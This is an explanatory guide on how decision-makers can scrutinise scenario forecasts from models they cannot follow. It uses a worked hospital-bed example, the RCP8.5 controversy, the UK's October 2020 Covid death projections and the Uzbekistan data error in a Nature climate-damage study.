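# How to scrutinise scenario forecasts from models you cannot fully understand

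## Scenario forecasts and why decision-makers cannot follow the models behind them

A scenario forecast is a model's quantified prediction of what would happen under stated assumptions. Health ministries use scenario forecasts to plan for epidemics, governments use them to set climate policy, and central banks use them to judge whether commercial banks could survive a recession. The ministers, regulators and board members who act on these forecasts rarely built the models, and many could not follow the workings even if they had the code. A model is opaque to a user who cannot follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. An opaque model may be good or bad, and its users have to judge which without being able to follow how it works.

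### What kind of statement a scenario forecast is

A scenario is a description of what would happen if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, from the UN body that assesses climate research, has a similar definition and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and the most useful forecasts come with a probability. A scenario forecast sits between the two, because it predicts an outcome but only on condition that the scenario comes true. The yearly test of large US banks gives an example of each:

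- Scenario: US unemployment rises to a peak of 10 per cent while house prices fall by about 30 per cent.
- Scenario forecast: if that happens, the combined capital ratio of the 32 banks in the test falls from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent.
- Forecast: there is a 5 per cent chance that US unemployment will reach 10 per cent by early 2028.

The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, published the recession scenario in February and warned against reading it as a prediction. The capital figures come from the results it released in June, which also include nearly $708 billion of projected losses. The 5 per cent is invented. The exercise has consequences even if nobody at the central bank believes that the recession is coming. According to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*, the results help to set how much capital each large bank must hold, although the Board has frozen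 those requirements until 2027 while it takes public comments on its models.

Some scenarios stay close to what people expect. US regulators publish a baseline scenario in the same document as a deliberately severe hypothetical one, and the baseline is in line with a survey of private economic forecasters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC, OCC release stress test scenarios* (2026).

Epidemiologists usually say "scenario projection" where other fields say scenario forecast. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, point out that forecasts also rest on assumptions, such as how people will behave or what governments will do. A forecaster includes the uncertainty about those assumptions in a single probability, while a scenario modeller fixes a few of them at chosen values and reports a separate result for each set of values. Runge and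 colleagues also describe how to turn scenario results into a forecast: choose scenarios that together cover the full range of uncertainty, give each a probability, and take the weighted average of the results. Running more scenarios does not produce a forecast without those weights.

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a US project that combines the projections of several research teams, warns that forecasting more than three or four weeks ahead is difficult even with the best models of emerging infections, because policy, behaviour and chance all intervene. Decisions about vaccines and hospitals need a view of several months. ECDC, the European Union's disease agency, also distinguishes short-term forecasts from the longer projections of its own modelling hub. With longer projections, modellers hope to compare courses of action even if they get the level of the epidemic wrong. *Scenario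 projections of COVID-19 burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung, Contamin and colleagues, 2025) reports projections that diverged from the actual course of the disease. Yet in each of its scenarios for how far the virus escapes immunity, recommending vaccination for everyone was projected to save thousands more lives than recommending it only for high-risk groups. This agreement is only between model results, and it can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the same winter under both policies.

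A label can make a scenario look like a forecast. In earlier years government modellers in Wales called their winter scenarios "Most Likely" and "Reasonable Worst Case". For the winter of 2025 to 2026 the Welsh Government's *Science Research Evidence* paper replaced both names with plainer ones such as low, moderate and severe, on the ground that it was too early to assume how the season would go. The name "Most Likely" had turned a scenario into a forecast without anyone working out a probability. By contrast, *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025), from the prediction-pooling website Metaculus, forecast that hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (another respiratory virus) would peak at 17.4 per 100,000 people, with an interval from 14.7 to 20.9. Events could prove this forecast wrong in a way that they cannot prove a scenario wrong, and they can test a scenario forecast only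 if something close to the scenario comes about.

### Four kinds of model

Many scenario forecasts come from simulations built from equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a narrow definition of a simulation as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. An epidemic simulation starts with the numbers of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, calculates how many move from one group to the next in a day, and repeats the calculation for every day of the winter. Models used in practice divide people much more finely. The model in *Scenario Modeling Methods*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has four vaccination categories, four age bands and eight groups of virus strains, making 128 combinations. It also sorts people who can still catch the virus by three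 levels of immunity. Agent-based models, a related family, replace the overall equations with rules for individual simulated people or firms, whose behaviour produces the large-scale pattern.

The modeller gives an optimisation model a goal, typically the lowest total cost, and constraints, such as a demand for electricity and a ceiling on emissions, and an algorithm searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies them. Some of the integrated assessment models behind climate policy, which join the economy, the energy system and the climate, work this way. The result is the plan a single cost-minimising planner would choose, so treating it as a prediction assumes that the world will behave like that planner. The IPCC's glossary traces its main emission scenarios to integrated assessment models, and climate modellers use concentrations calculated from such scenarios as inputs, so their projections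 are conditional on those scenarios.

Statistical and machine-learning models project patterns in past data forward. Some are very simple. In the Welsh Government's list of four influenza scenarios for Wales, the severe one repeats the figures from the winter of 2022 to 2023, and the high one repeats those from 2024 to 2025. The moderate and low scenarios come from two standard techniques for extending a series of numbers. One allows for the seasons, and the other averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. The very large models include neural networks, which adjust thousands or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until their outputs fit the data. A neural network may contain no equation about infection or hospitals that a person wrote.

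Language models, the newest kind, are neural networks that learn from text. Given a question about the future, and often a set of news reports, a language model produces a probability and a written explanation. Researchers can score the probability as they would any other forecast. The explanation is harder to deal with. The network generates it too, so it may describe what produced the probability or may only sound plausible, yet it looks like the explanation that decision-makers lack with other kinds of model.

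### Where the opacity comes from

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the word "opacity" into the study of simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque, because their computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Until the 1940s, a scientist could in principle work through the steps between a theory and its prediction.

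Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this definition too narrow. A scientist could know all the relevant elements if each were something large, such as the state of the simulated climate in a given year. If each element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant. Beisbart then imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a run but might still be unable to say what the result would have been under slightly different assumptions. Beisbart's example is a British climate model that gave a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A person can learn the model's starting state and equations, and can find good evidence that the program solves them properly, but it is much harder to work out in one's head how a different treatment of clouds would change the 0.44. Beisbart therefore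 proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

This second account seems more useful for decision-makers. A minister needs to know whether the advice would change if fewer people fell ill, and hardly ever needs to know whether the program multiplied correctly on simulated day 40. Susan gets stuck on questions like the minister's, and the people who built the model may too. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg as saying that climate modellers do not always fully understand which features of their models account for the successes and failures.

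Secrecy, like complexity, can make a model opaque. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which the institution running a system could find out the reasons for an output but the person affected by it cannot.

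Lack of training also makes models hard to follow, for insiders as well as the public. Kolkman spent two and a half years studying eight models in the British and Dutch governments, including one for pensions policy and one for the Dutch economy, and describes them on the LSE Impact Blog as relatively simple. Yet one practitioner who knew the spreadsheets and could explain how they applied each parameter had "no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place". Some of this apparent lack of expertise may be a lack of records, since statistical training can't tell someone where a number came from if nobody wrote it down.

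The last source of opacity is specific to machine learning. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the training of a neural network is well understood, and students in a first course often write the procedure themselves, but the network it produces is hard to understand. Its parameters have no plain meaning. In an epidemic simulation, a parameter of 0.02 might be the share of infected people who go to hospital, which a doctor can compare with admission records. A value of 0.02 inside a neural network usually corresponds to nothing a doctor could look up. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) extends the point to the features that a network builds from its data, which may stand for quantities with no clear meaning to scientists in the field.

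A vendor can remove the obstacle of secrecy by publishing its program or opening it to a court's own expert. Disclosure helps less when decision-makers lack the training to read the model, but it lets them bring in a reviewer, someone who tests the model for them and did not build it. The Federal Reserve's decision to put its stress-test models out for comment works this way, because bankers and academics can look for mistakes on behalf of a public that would never open the documents.

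Disclosure helps only a little when a model is too complex to follow. A reviewer who has the code can rerun the simulation and test it on problems with known answers, but still cannot follow a full run line by line. Disclosing learned parameters helps very little. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) observes that developers typically have access to the parameter values already, and that for many people those values are the wrong thing to look at. Publishing them only puts everyone else in the developers' position. Müller goes further and argues that some systems remain opaque even to experts making their best efforts. However, a model owner, the team or firm that builds and runs the model, may say that it is "too complex to explain" when the real obstacle is a commercial contract or a missing file. It is worth asking the owner which obstacle applies, because a contract can be changed and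 a missing file can sometimes be found.

### What outsiders can examine

A great deal about a model is open to inspection without following its inner logic. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, treat simulators of every type as mappings from inputs to outputs, which an analyst can probe from outside whatever the machinery between them. For a decision-maker, five things are within reach:

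- The inputs: which data and parameters went in, which parts the model owner borrowed from elsewhere, and whether anyone kept a record of where they came from.
- The response to changes. A reviewer can alter an input, run the model again and see what moves. *Black Boxes and the Role of Modeling in Environmental Policy Making* (2021) recommends letting the people affected by a policy do this themselves, since they can learn how the results behave even while the workings stay hidden.
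- Past performance. The Welsh Government sets its scenarios for the previous winter against the admissions that hospitals then recorded, a comparison that requires no knowledge of the statistics behind them.
- The value parameters, which are numbers expressing how much one outcome matters against another. A discount rate, which sets the weight of future costs against present ones, is the usual example. Someone chose it, and a decision-maker is as entitled to an opinion about it as the modeller is.
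- The process of making and review: who built the model and for what purpose, who checked it, and whether the checker had the power to insist on a correction.

Doboszewski and Elder argue that outside checks can establish that an opaque method is reliable if independent methods are available to test its results. That does not settle whether a public body may act on those results. Each of these checks can fail in its own ways.

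### A city and its hospital beds

Imagine a city of one million people that expects a wave of a new respiratory infection. It has 600 hospital beds for such patients and can buy 400 more for £20 million. The council has hired a model owner, whose model puts the peak demand for beds at:

peak beds = population × share infected × share of those hospitalised × share of patients in hospital at the peak

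The city has 1,000,000 people. Of those infected, 2% go to hospital, and 20% of those patients are there on the busiest day. If a fifth of the city is infected, that means 200,000 infections, 4,000 hospital patients over the whole wave, and 800 beds in use at the peak. The model owner supplies three scenarios, which differ only in the share of people infected.

| Scenario | Share infected | Peak beds needed | Compared with 600 beds |
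|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 400 | 200 to spare |
| Central | 0.2 | 800 | 200 short |
| High | 0.25 | 1,000 | 400 short |

The task facing this invented city is an ordinary one. For winter 2025 to 2026, the Welsh Government estimated that influenza patients would fill between 153 and 487 beds at the peak in its low, moderate and high scenarios, and 602 in its severe one. Wales has about three million people, so the invented wave is far worse than a normal influenza season.

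A real model of this kind would look more like the CDC's, with its many combinations of age, vaccination and strain, and would be far too large to write down. The one-line formula stands in for it so that a reader can follow each test and see what the test catches. The council sees only the three bed counts, which come from a model it cannot follow.

The council also needs a way to compare the price of the beds with the harm they might prevent. Suppose that in any wave that passes 600 beds, the extra beds avert 25 deaths, and that the city values each death averted at £2 million. The purchase then averts a loss of £50 million. If the wave stays at or below 600 beds, the purchase averts nothing. (A real analysis would let the number of deaths grow with the size of the shortfall. Here it is 25 however large the shortfall is.)

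Let *p* be the probability that the wave passes 600 beds. If the council does not buy, it can expect to lose *p* × £50 million that it could have saved. If it buys, it pays £20 million whatever happens. Buying is the better choice when

*p* × 50 > 20, that is, when *p* > 20/50 = 0.4.

This threshold is the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which acting is worth its cost. It equals the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting averts. A council that buys comes out £30 million ahead if the wave passes 600 beds and £20 million behind if it does not. At a probability of 0.4, the expected gain is 0.4 × £30 million = £12 million and the expected loss is 0.6 × £20 million = £12 million, so the council breaks even.

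The council needs only a reason to place *p* above or below 0.4, because an adviser who thinks it is 0.6 and another who thinks it is 0.9 should both vote to buy. The model owner has not given such a reason. The share of scenarios that exceed 600 beds, two out of three, is not an estimate of *p*, because the model owner chose which scenarios to run and how many. The owner could have lowered that share by adding two more low scenarios, without learning anything new about the infection.

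## Fixing the decision and what the model's output claims

### Writing the decision down first

Before looking at any results, the decision-maker should write down the decision, the options, the date by which someone must choose, and the output that would change the choice. The city's note could be very short:

- Decision: whether to add hospital beds before the wave arrives.
- Options: buy 400 beds for £20 million, or manage with the present 600.
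- Date: the last day on which the supplier can still deliver in time.
- Output that would change the choice: the probability that the wave passes 600 beds, set against the break-even probability of 0.4.

With this note, the council can see that it still lacks the number it needs. It can also see which arguments it can skip, such as whether the high scenario means 1,000 beds or 950, since the purchase averts the same 25 deaths either way. Both points are harder to notice once the council has seen an alarming figure.

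### Adequacy for purpose

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science who works on climate modelling, argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that a model is good or bad only for a stated use. Parker calls this adequacy for purpose, and says it depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances, as well as on how closely the model matches the world.

Suppose the city's model owner is right that 4,000 people will go to hospital over the whole wave, but wrong that 20% of them will be in hospital on the busiest day. The model is then adequate for ordering medicines but not for buying beds. If its results arrive after the bed supplier's deadline, it is inadequate for buying beds however accurate it is. An unlikely scenario can still be adequate for its purpose, as in the Federal Reserve's stress test.

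For a decision-maker, the idea comes down to four questions for the model owner:

- What did you build the model for? If the answer is something other than the decision on the note, the owner should explain why the model can bear the new use.
- Which outcomes does it leave out? The city's bed counts include no nurses, and a bed without a nurse treats nobody.
- How likely is each scenario? "We don't know" is an acceptable answer, but the council has to hear it before it votes.
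- Who chose the scenarios, and for whom? People who plan for emergencies tend to want bad cases, and a set made for them will be full of bad cases.

### A worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate researchers ran into problems with a scenario called RCP8.5 because they had not asked such questions. It was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways", a shared set of greenhouse-gas futures for climate modellers. The number is its radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists its assumptions as high population growth, low income growth and modest improvements in energy efficiency. It also assumed no climate policy. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) adds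 that, in the scenario, carbon dioxide emissions tripled by 2100 and coal use grew five-fold. The scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches a similar forcing with fewer people, higher incomes and heavy energy demand.

When researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, they meant it to represent the high end of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature, at roughly the 90th percentile. Sarofim and colleagues point out that nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so the percentile does not imply a one-in-ten chance.

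Even so, people came to treat RCP8.5 as the expected future. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, found that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies focused on it, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The name also had some superficial support. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that global emissions had grown by 30% in the decade before 2011 and roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s.

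A planner who relied on such a study would have mistaken a worst case for a forecast without seeing the energy modellers' assumptions. But using RCP8.5 in planning was not always wrong. A US executive order of May 2025 criticised federal agencies for using it to assess a "higher" warming scenario, which is what it was for. The order's stronger point was that presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading.

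In January 2020 Hausfather and Peters wrote in *Nature* that researchers should stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), noting that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of the argument. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think doing so would settle much. In August Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found it within 1% of total historical emissions, and the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

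Agreement within 1% on past totals is weak evidence about 2100, because scenarios share most of their early history and spread apart later. McSweeney and colleagues report that over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium scenario. But Schwalm and colleagues were mainly defending the use of RCP8.5 to measure physical risk over the next few decades, while Hausfather and Peters were attacking its use to describe where the world was heading by 2100, so both could be right.

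### The 2026 revision

In April 2026, the scientists who design scenarios for the next round of climate-model runs dropped the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the old high end of the range. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that these levels "have become implausible" because of trends in the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent course of emissions. By "plausible" they mean having a non-negligible likelihood, and they say that this is a subjective judgment.

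Their new top scenario, named High, has emissions as high as they consider plausible if governments roll back existing climate policy. The team released the underlying data in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared the scenarios and ran both through the same simple climate model:

| | SSP5-8.5 | New High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | about 126 | 55 |
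| Total CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | about 7,600 | 3,820 |
| Warming by 2100, central estimate | about 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

One reading of this history is that people misused a worst case as a forecast. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to design both generations of scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a low-probability, high-risk scenario that had "never been a likely outcome". On this view, most of the fall from 126 to 55 billion tonnes corrects a misunderstanding, and anyone who presents the whole fall as progress is repeating that misunderstanding.

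The other reading is that RCP8.5 was a legitimate test of high-end risk which policy and cheaper renewables have since made much less likely. Chris Smith, another author of the April paper, said that the scenario "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 but has become implausible because the world has lowered its emissions trajectory.

Sarofim and colleagues quantify this second reading. They combined 10,000 emission projections based on experts' judgments with about a thousand versions of a simple climate model. They estimated a 0.03% chance that emissions in 2100 exceed those of SSP5-8.5. The chance that forcing exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre was about 0.5%, rising to about 7% by 2150. Forcing is likelier than emissions to pass the old level because the responses of the carbon cycle and methane are also uncertain and could add to human emissions. The claim that these emissions are implausible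 is therefore separate from the claim that this much heating is, and someone designing a sea wall to last until 2150 needs to judge the second. Sarofim and colleagues still consider such a scenario useful for working out how damage grows with temperature, studying the climate after 2100, and preparing for unlikely disasters.

The two readings are compatible, and Hausfather, Peters and Forster try to estimate how much truth there is in each. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than the new scenario in which current policies continue. They take the average of the published no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, as their baseline, and so attribute around 0.7°C of the gap to real progress and the remaining 1°C to RCP8.5 being misread as the expected path. The average is the weak point, because a collection of scenarios is not a probability distribution, as was also true in 2011, and they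 accept that nobody can know the true baseline. But two outside estimates from before the Paris Agreement, 3.5°C and 3.6°C, are close to theirs. If these estimates are roughly right, misreading accounts for more of the gap than progress does.

In May 2026 President Trump misread the revision, declaring that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 was not a prediction, and that the IPCC neither develops such scenarios nor decides when to retire them.

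Van Vuuren and colleagues answer all four opening questions about their new set, which makes their paper a useful model for other owners:

- Purpose: to supply climate models with paths for emissions and land use.
- Left out: the harm that climate change itself would do to economies, farming and ecosystems. Other researchers add those effects later, and including them twice would count them double. The omission matters most in the high scenarios, where the harm would be greatest.
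- Likelihood: they assign no probabilities, because the available methods need judgments that the field does not widely share. They expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle.
- Choice: a steering committee designed the set, with an advisory group of more than 80 people and several rounds of review.

They also warn against treating the Medium scenario, which freezes current policies, as the "most likely" one. A council that wants an expected temperature for 2060 will not find one by picking the middle scenario, even though that scenario seems the obvious candidate for the next "business as usual".

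### The slide of 31 October 2020

Climate researchers had years to work out what RCP8.5 meant, but British ministers had days to do the same for projections of Covid deaths. On 31 October 2020, the government's scientific advisers showed the public a chart of possible winter Covid deaths in England, with the highest curve peaking at more than 4,000 a day. Boris Johnson then announced a second national lockdown, saying that "no responsible PM can ignore the message of those figures" (*Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, 2020).

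*Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) presents the chart as early working analysis from the week of 9 October and correctly labels its curves, in capitals, as scenarios and not predictions or forecasts. Three days later, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, explained the curves' purpose to MPs, as recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Several academic groups had made them to help draw up a new "reasonable worst-case scenario" for planning. The groups were told to assume that each infected person would infect between 1.3 and 1.5 others, and that this number might rise by 10% over the winter.

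By the time the public saw the chart, anyone could check its first few weeks. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, read the values for 1 November off the curves:

| Modelling group | Deaths a day projected for 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
| Imperial College | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| Warwick | 234 |
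| Actual average | just over 200 |

The top row shows the model that produced the 4,000 figure. Two of the others were fairly close. The BBC reported in *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* that the model's owners had already produced a lower estimate, which the advisers did not use in the briefing. The day before Parliament was to vote, an MP asked what assumptions gave the curve its unusual shape, and Vallance replied only that they would be published in full.

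It doesn't follow that the lockdown was a mistake. The decision depended on whether hospitals would run out of room, and other evidence addressed that more directly. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the same committee that the number of Covid patients in English hospitals had risen from 536 on 7 September to more than 10,000. Vallance pointed MPs to the six-week projections, which had matched events well over the previous month and showed hospital admissions passing the spring peak towards the end of November. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* reported that officials found an error in these projections too, and cut the upper end of their range for early December from about 1,500 deaths a day to about 1,000.

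The committee's chair, Greg Clark, saw why the size of the peak still mattered. The health service had coped with around 1,000 deaths a day in the spring wave. If it could cope again, ministers had more choices than if it faced four times as many. A note written beforehand would have listed hospital capacity as the output to watch, and the figure of 4,000 deaths a day could have stayed in the planning documents.

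The statistics regulator complained about a lack of openness and did not rule on whether the 4,000 was accurate. *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2020) noted that the government had published the sources for the slides three days late and had not shared the data and assumptions behind the worst-case scenario. It said that when ministers refer to a model in public, they should publish the outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time. In the regulator's covering letter, *Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*, Humpherson warned of the "potential to confuse the public". In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance (2020) agreed that timely publication mattered, but replied that the Government Office for Science did not own the data, which sometimes caused delays.

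### How much scrutiny to buy

Scrutiny takes money and time, and the figures in the city's note put a rough ceiling on what it is worth. Suppose the council puts the probability of passing 600 beds at 0.4, where buying and not buying come out equal. An adviser who knew which wave was coming would let it buy only when the beds were needed, which is worth 0.4 × £30 million = £12 million. If the council puts the probability at 0.9, it will buy anyway. The adviser could then only save it £20 million in the one case in ten where the beds would stand empty, which is worth £2 million. Real reviewers are fallible and so worth less than this, but checking is still worth most when the findings could change the vote.

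The ceiling rises with the stakes. For a city ten times larger, with every sum ten times greater, the £12 million would become £120 million. High stakes also make small probabilities worth investigating. Sarofim and colleagues note that some experts recommend limiting the annual risk of a large nuclear release to one in a million, whereas few people carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is below 10%. They settle on 1% for a general-purpose high climate scenario, but accept that others might choose differently.

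A decision that is easy to reverse needs less checking. Suppose the supplier would take unused beds back for £15 million. A mistaken purchase would then cost £5 million instead of £20 million. At a probability of 0.4 the council should buy, and the infallible adviser would be worth only £3 million (0.6 × £5 million). Delay can be irreversible too. Whitty told MPs that the people then in hospital had caught the virus weeks earlier, so waiting a fortnight for better evidence would have meant accepting another fortnight of infections. The date therefore belongs on the note, because a review that finishes after it cannot inform this decision.

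A model also needs more scrutiny when someone uses it outside its original purpose, even if it has served that purpose well for years. US bank regulators' guidance on model risk ties the depth of checking to a model's importance and use. If the owner of the city's model built it to order vaccines, its users may have compared the share of people infected with real data many times, but never checked the figure that 20% of patients are in hospital on the busiest day, because vaccine orders don't depend on it. The bed count does, so the reviewer should start with that figure.

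## Tracing the data and borrowed parts

The council's reviewer starts with one of the model's inputs, the 20% of patients who are in hospital on the busiest day, and has to find its source. Provenance is the record of where each input, dataset and borrowed component came from.

### The provenance check

The reviewer first lists everything that entered the model from outside: datasets, other people's equations, and experts' guesses. The reviewer then traces each item to its origin, which often lies further back than the first citation. A manual may cite a paper for a number that came from an older paper, which may in turn have taken it from one hospital's records. Sometimes the reviewer can't find the origin. Last, the reviewer marks the items on which the headline number depends.

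For the city, suppose the check turns up the following:

| Input | Value | Kind | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 | Dataset | National census |
| Share infected | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.25 | Expert guess | The model owner's judgement |
| Share of those hospitalised | 2% | Dataset | Hospital records from cities that the infection reached earlier |
| Share of patients in hospital at the peak | 20% | Borrowed | A report that averaged five past outbreaks of other infections |

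The formula multiplies all four inputs, so a 10% error in any of them changes the bed count by 10%, and the reviewer has to mark all four. In large models, many inputs barely affect a given output, so marking the ones that matter saves a lot of work. Here the population needs no further checking, and the owner openly presents the shares infected as assumptions. The last row is the worrying one, because the council did not know that the 20% came from other diseases.

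### Scoring an input with NUSAP

In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who studied the use of science in policy, proposed a notation for showing how much trust a number deserves. They called it NUSAP, after its five parts. For the 20% figure, they might read:

- Numeral: 20.
- Unit: per cent of all the wave's hospital patients, counted on the busiest day.
- Spread: 14 to 40, the lowest and highest of the five outbreaks.
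- Assessment: an expert's verdict on the number, here "rough, with one outbreak far above the rest".
- Pedigree: a score for the way people arrived at the number.

A common way to score pedigree is to give 0 to 4 points on each of several criteria:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: is this the quantity the model needs? | 2 | The outbreaks were of other infections, whose patients may stay longer or leave sooner |
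| Empirical basis: how much direct measurement is there? | 3 | Real hospital records, but only five outbreaks |
| Method: how sound was the working? | 1 | A plain average of records that nobody had checked |
| Validation: has anyone compared it with independent data? | 0 | No |

The total is 6 out of 16, whereas a census count might get 15. Another reviewer could easily give 5 or 8, so the separate scores matter more than the total. The zero is the most useful score because the city's hospitals could compare the 20% figure with their records of past winters before the vote.

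Pedigree needs its own score because modellers usually calculate the spread from the data they have and assume those data are sound. The spread can therefore look reassuring even when the data are wrong.

### How one study entered the central banks' scenarios

In April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used past records to measure how economic growth in regions within countries had responded to temperature and rainfall, then applied those relationships to the projected climate. They estimated that incomes would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. Their figure for 2100 was 62%, which Retraction Watch (2025) reports was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates.

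The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and financial supervisors that publishes climate scenarios for testing banks and planning policy. Its modellers estimate the cost of warming with a damage function, an equation that turns changes in the climate into lost economic output. In November 2024 the NGFS released Phase V, the fifth version of its long-term scenarios, with a damage function taken from Kotz and colleagues (NGFS, 2024). The projected loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2% to 7% in the scenario with the strongest climate policy, and from 5% to 15% if current policies continue.

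The previous function covered only average temperature. The new one added rainfall and swings in temperature, and allowed each climate shock to reduce growth for up to ten years. The NGFS attributed most of the increase to these lingering effects. The NGFS also switched from adverse assumptions to mid-range ones. That change alone should have lowered the losses, so the new function probably added more than the comparison shows.

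The NGFS did warn that the estimates were highly uncertain, and it had a reason for choosing a high one. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* describes the Kotz losses as "severe but plausible", which is what a stress test needs. But a severe estimate is useful in a stress test only if the severity comes from the climate, not a data error.

### Uzbekistan

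In August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang. They had found that one country was responsible for most of the estimated loss. The Daily Climate, summarising a Washington Post report, gives the figures:

| Estimated loss | All countries | Without Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 62% | 23% |

In the study's data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by nearly 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures put the country's growth over the past 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7% a year, according to the news agency Fergana.

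PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports, and those from 2000 onwards from Uzbekistan's statistical agency. Someone had converted the earlier figures into local currency at the market exchange rate instead of a rate that adjusts for price differences between countries. This mistake left a huge gap between the figures for 1999 and 2000, where the two sources met.

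A small economy can affect a world estimate so much because standard regression methods square the distance between each observation and the fitted line, so a miss of 90 percentage points counts 900 times as much as a miss of 3. If the weather in Uzbekistan was unusual in the year of the false collapse, the regression would attribute part of the collapse to weather and apply that effect to every country.

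The study's published range for mid-century was 11% to 29%. Without Uzbekistan, the estimate falls to 6%, which is below that range. Even a user who took the stated uncertainty seriously would have had no warning that the figure could be so low.

### The leave-one-out test

The Daily Herald reports that Hsiang and two graduate students found the error by removing data. Reviewers usually do this check as a leave-one-out test, rerunning the analysis once for each country or source with only that one left out. If one omission changes the result far more than the others do, the reviewer examines the data that was left out.

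The council's reviewer can run the test by hand on the five outbreaks behind the 20% figure. Suppose the shares of patients in hospital at the peak were 14%, 15%, 15%, 16% and 40%. Their average is 20%, which gives 800 beds in the central scenario. Leaving out any one of the first four raises the average to between 21% and 21.5%, and the bed count to between 840 and 860. Leaving out the fifth lowers the average to 15% and the bed count to 600, which is the number of beds the city has.

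The reviewer can't tell from the test whether to discard the fifth outbreak. The hospital may have counted outpatients by mistake, in which case the reviewer should discard the 40% figure. But if the outbreak was real and struck everyone within a fortnight, it is the most important of the five for a city worried about running out of beds. The reviewer has to check the hospital's records to find out.

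Anyone with the data and the code could have run this test on the Kotz study. It requires one rerun per country, fewer than 200, and no knowledge of climate science. PIK's catalogue entry for the paper links to a public deposit of supplementary material. An NGFS analyst or a large bank could have found the problem before Phase V came out, and the odd growth figures would have stood out even in a simple plot.

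The test can miss an error if it leaves out too little data at a time. Dropping one Uzbek region at a time would have left the same conversion error in the other regions, so the result might hardly have changed. The test also misses errors that affect every country alike, and it can miss two bad entries if removing either one alone changes little.

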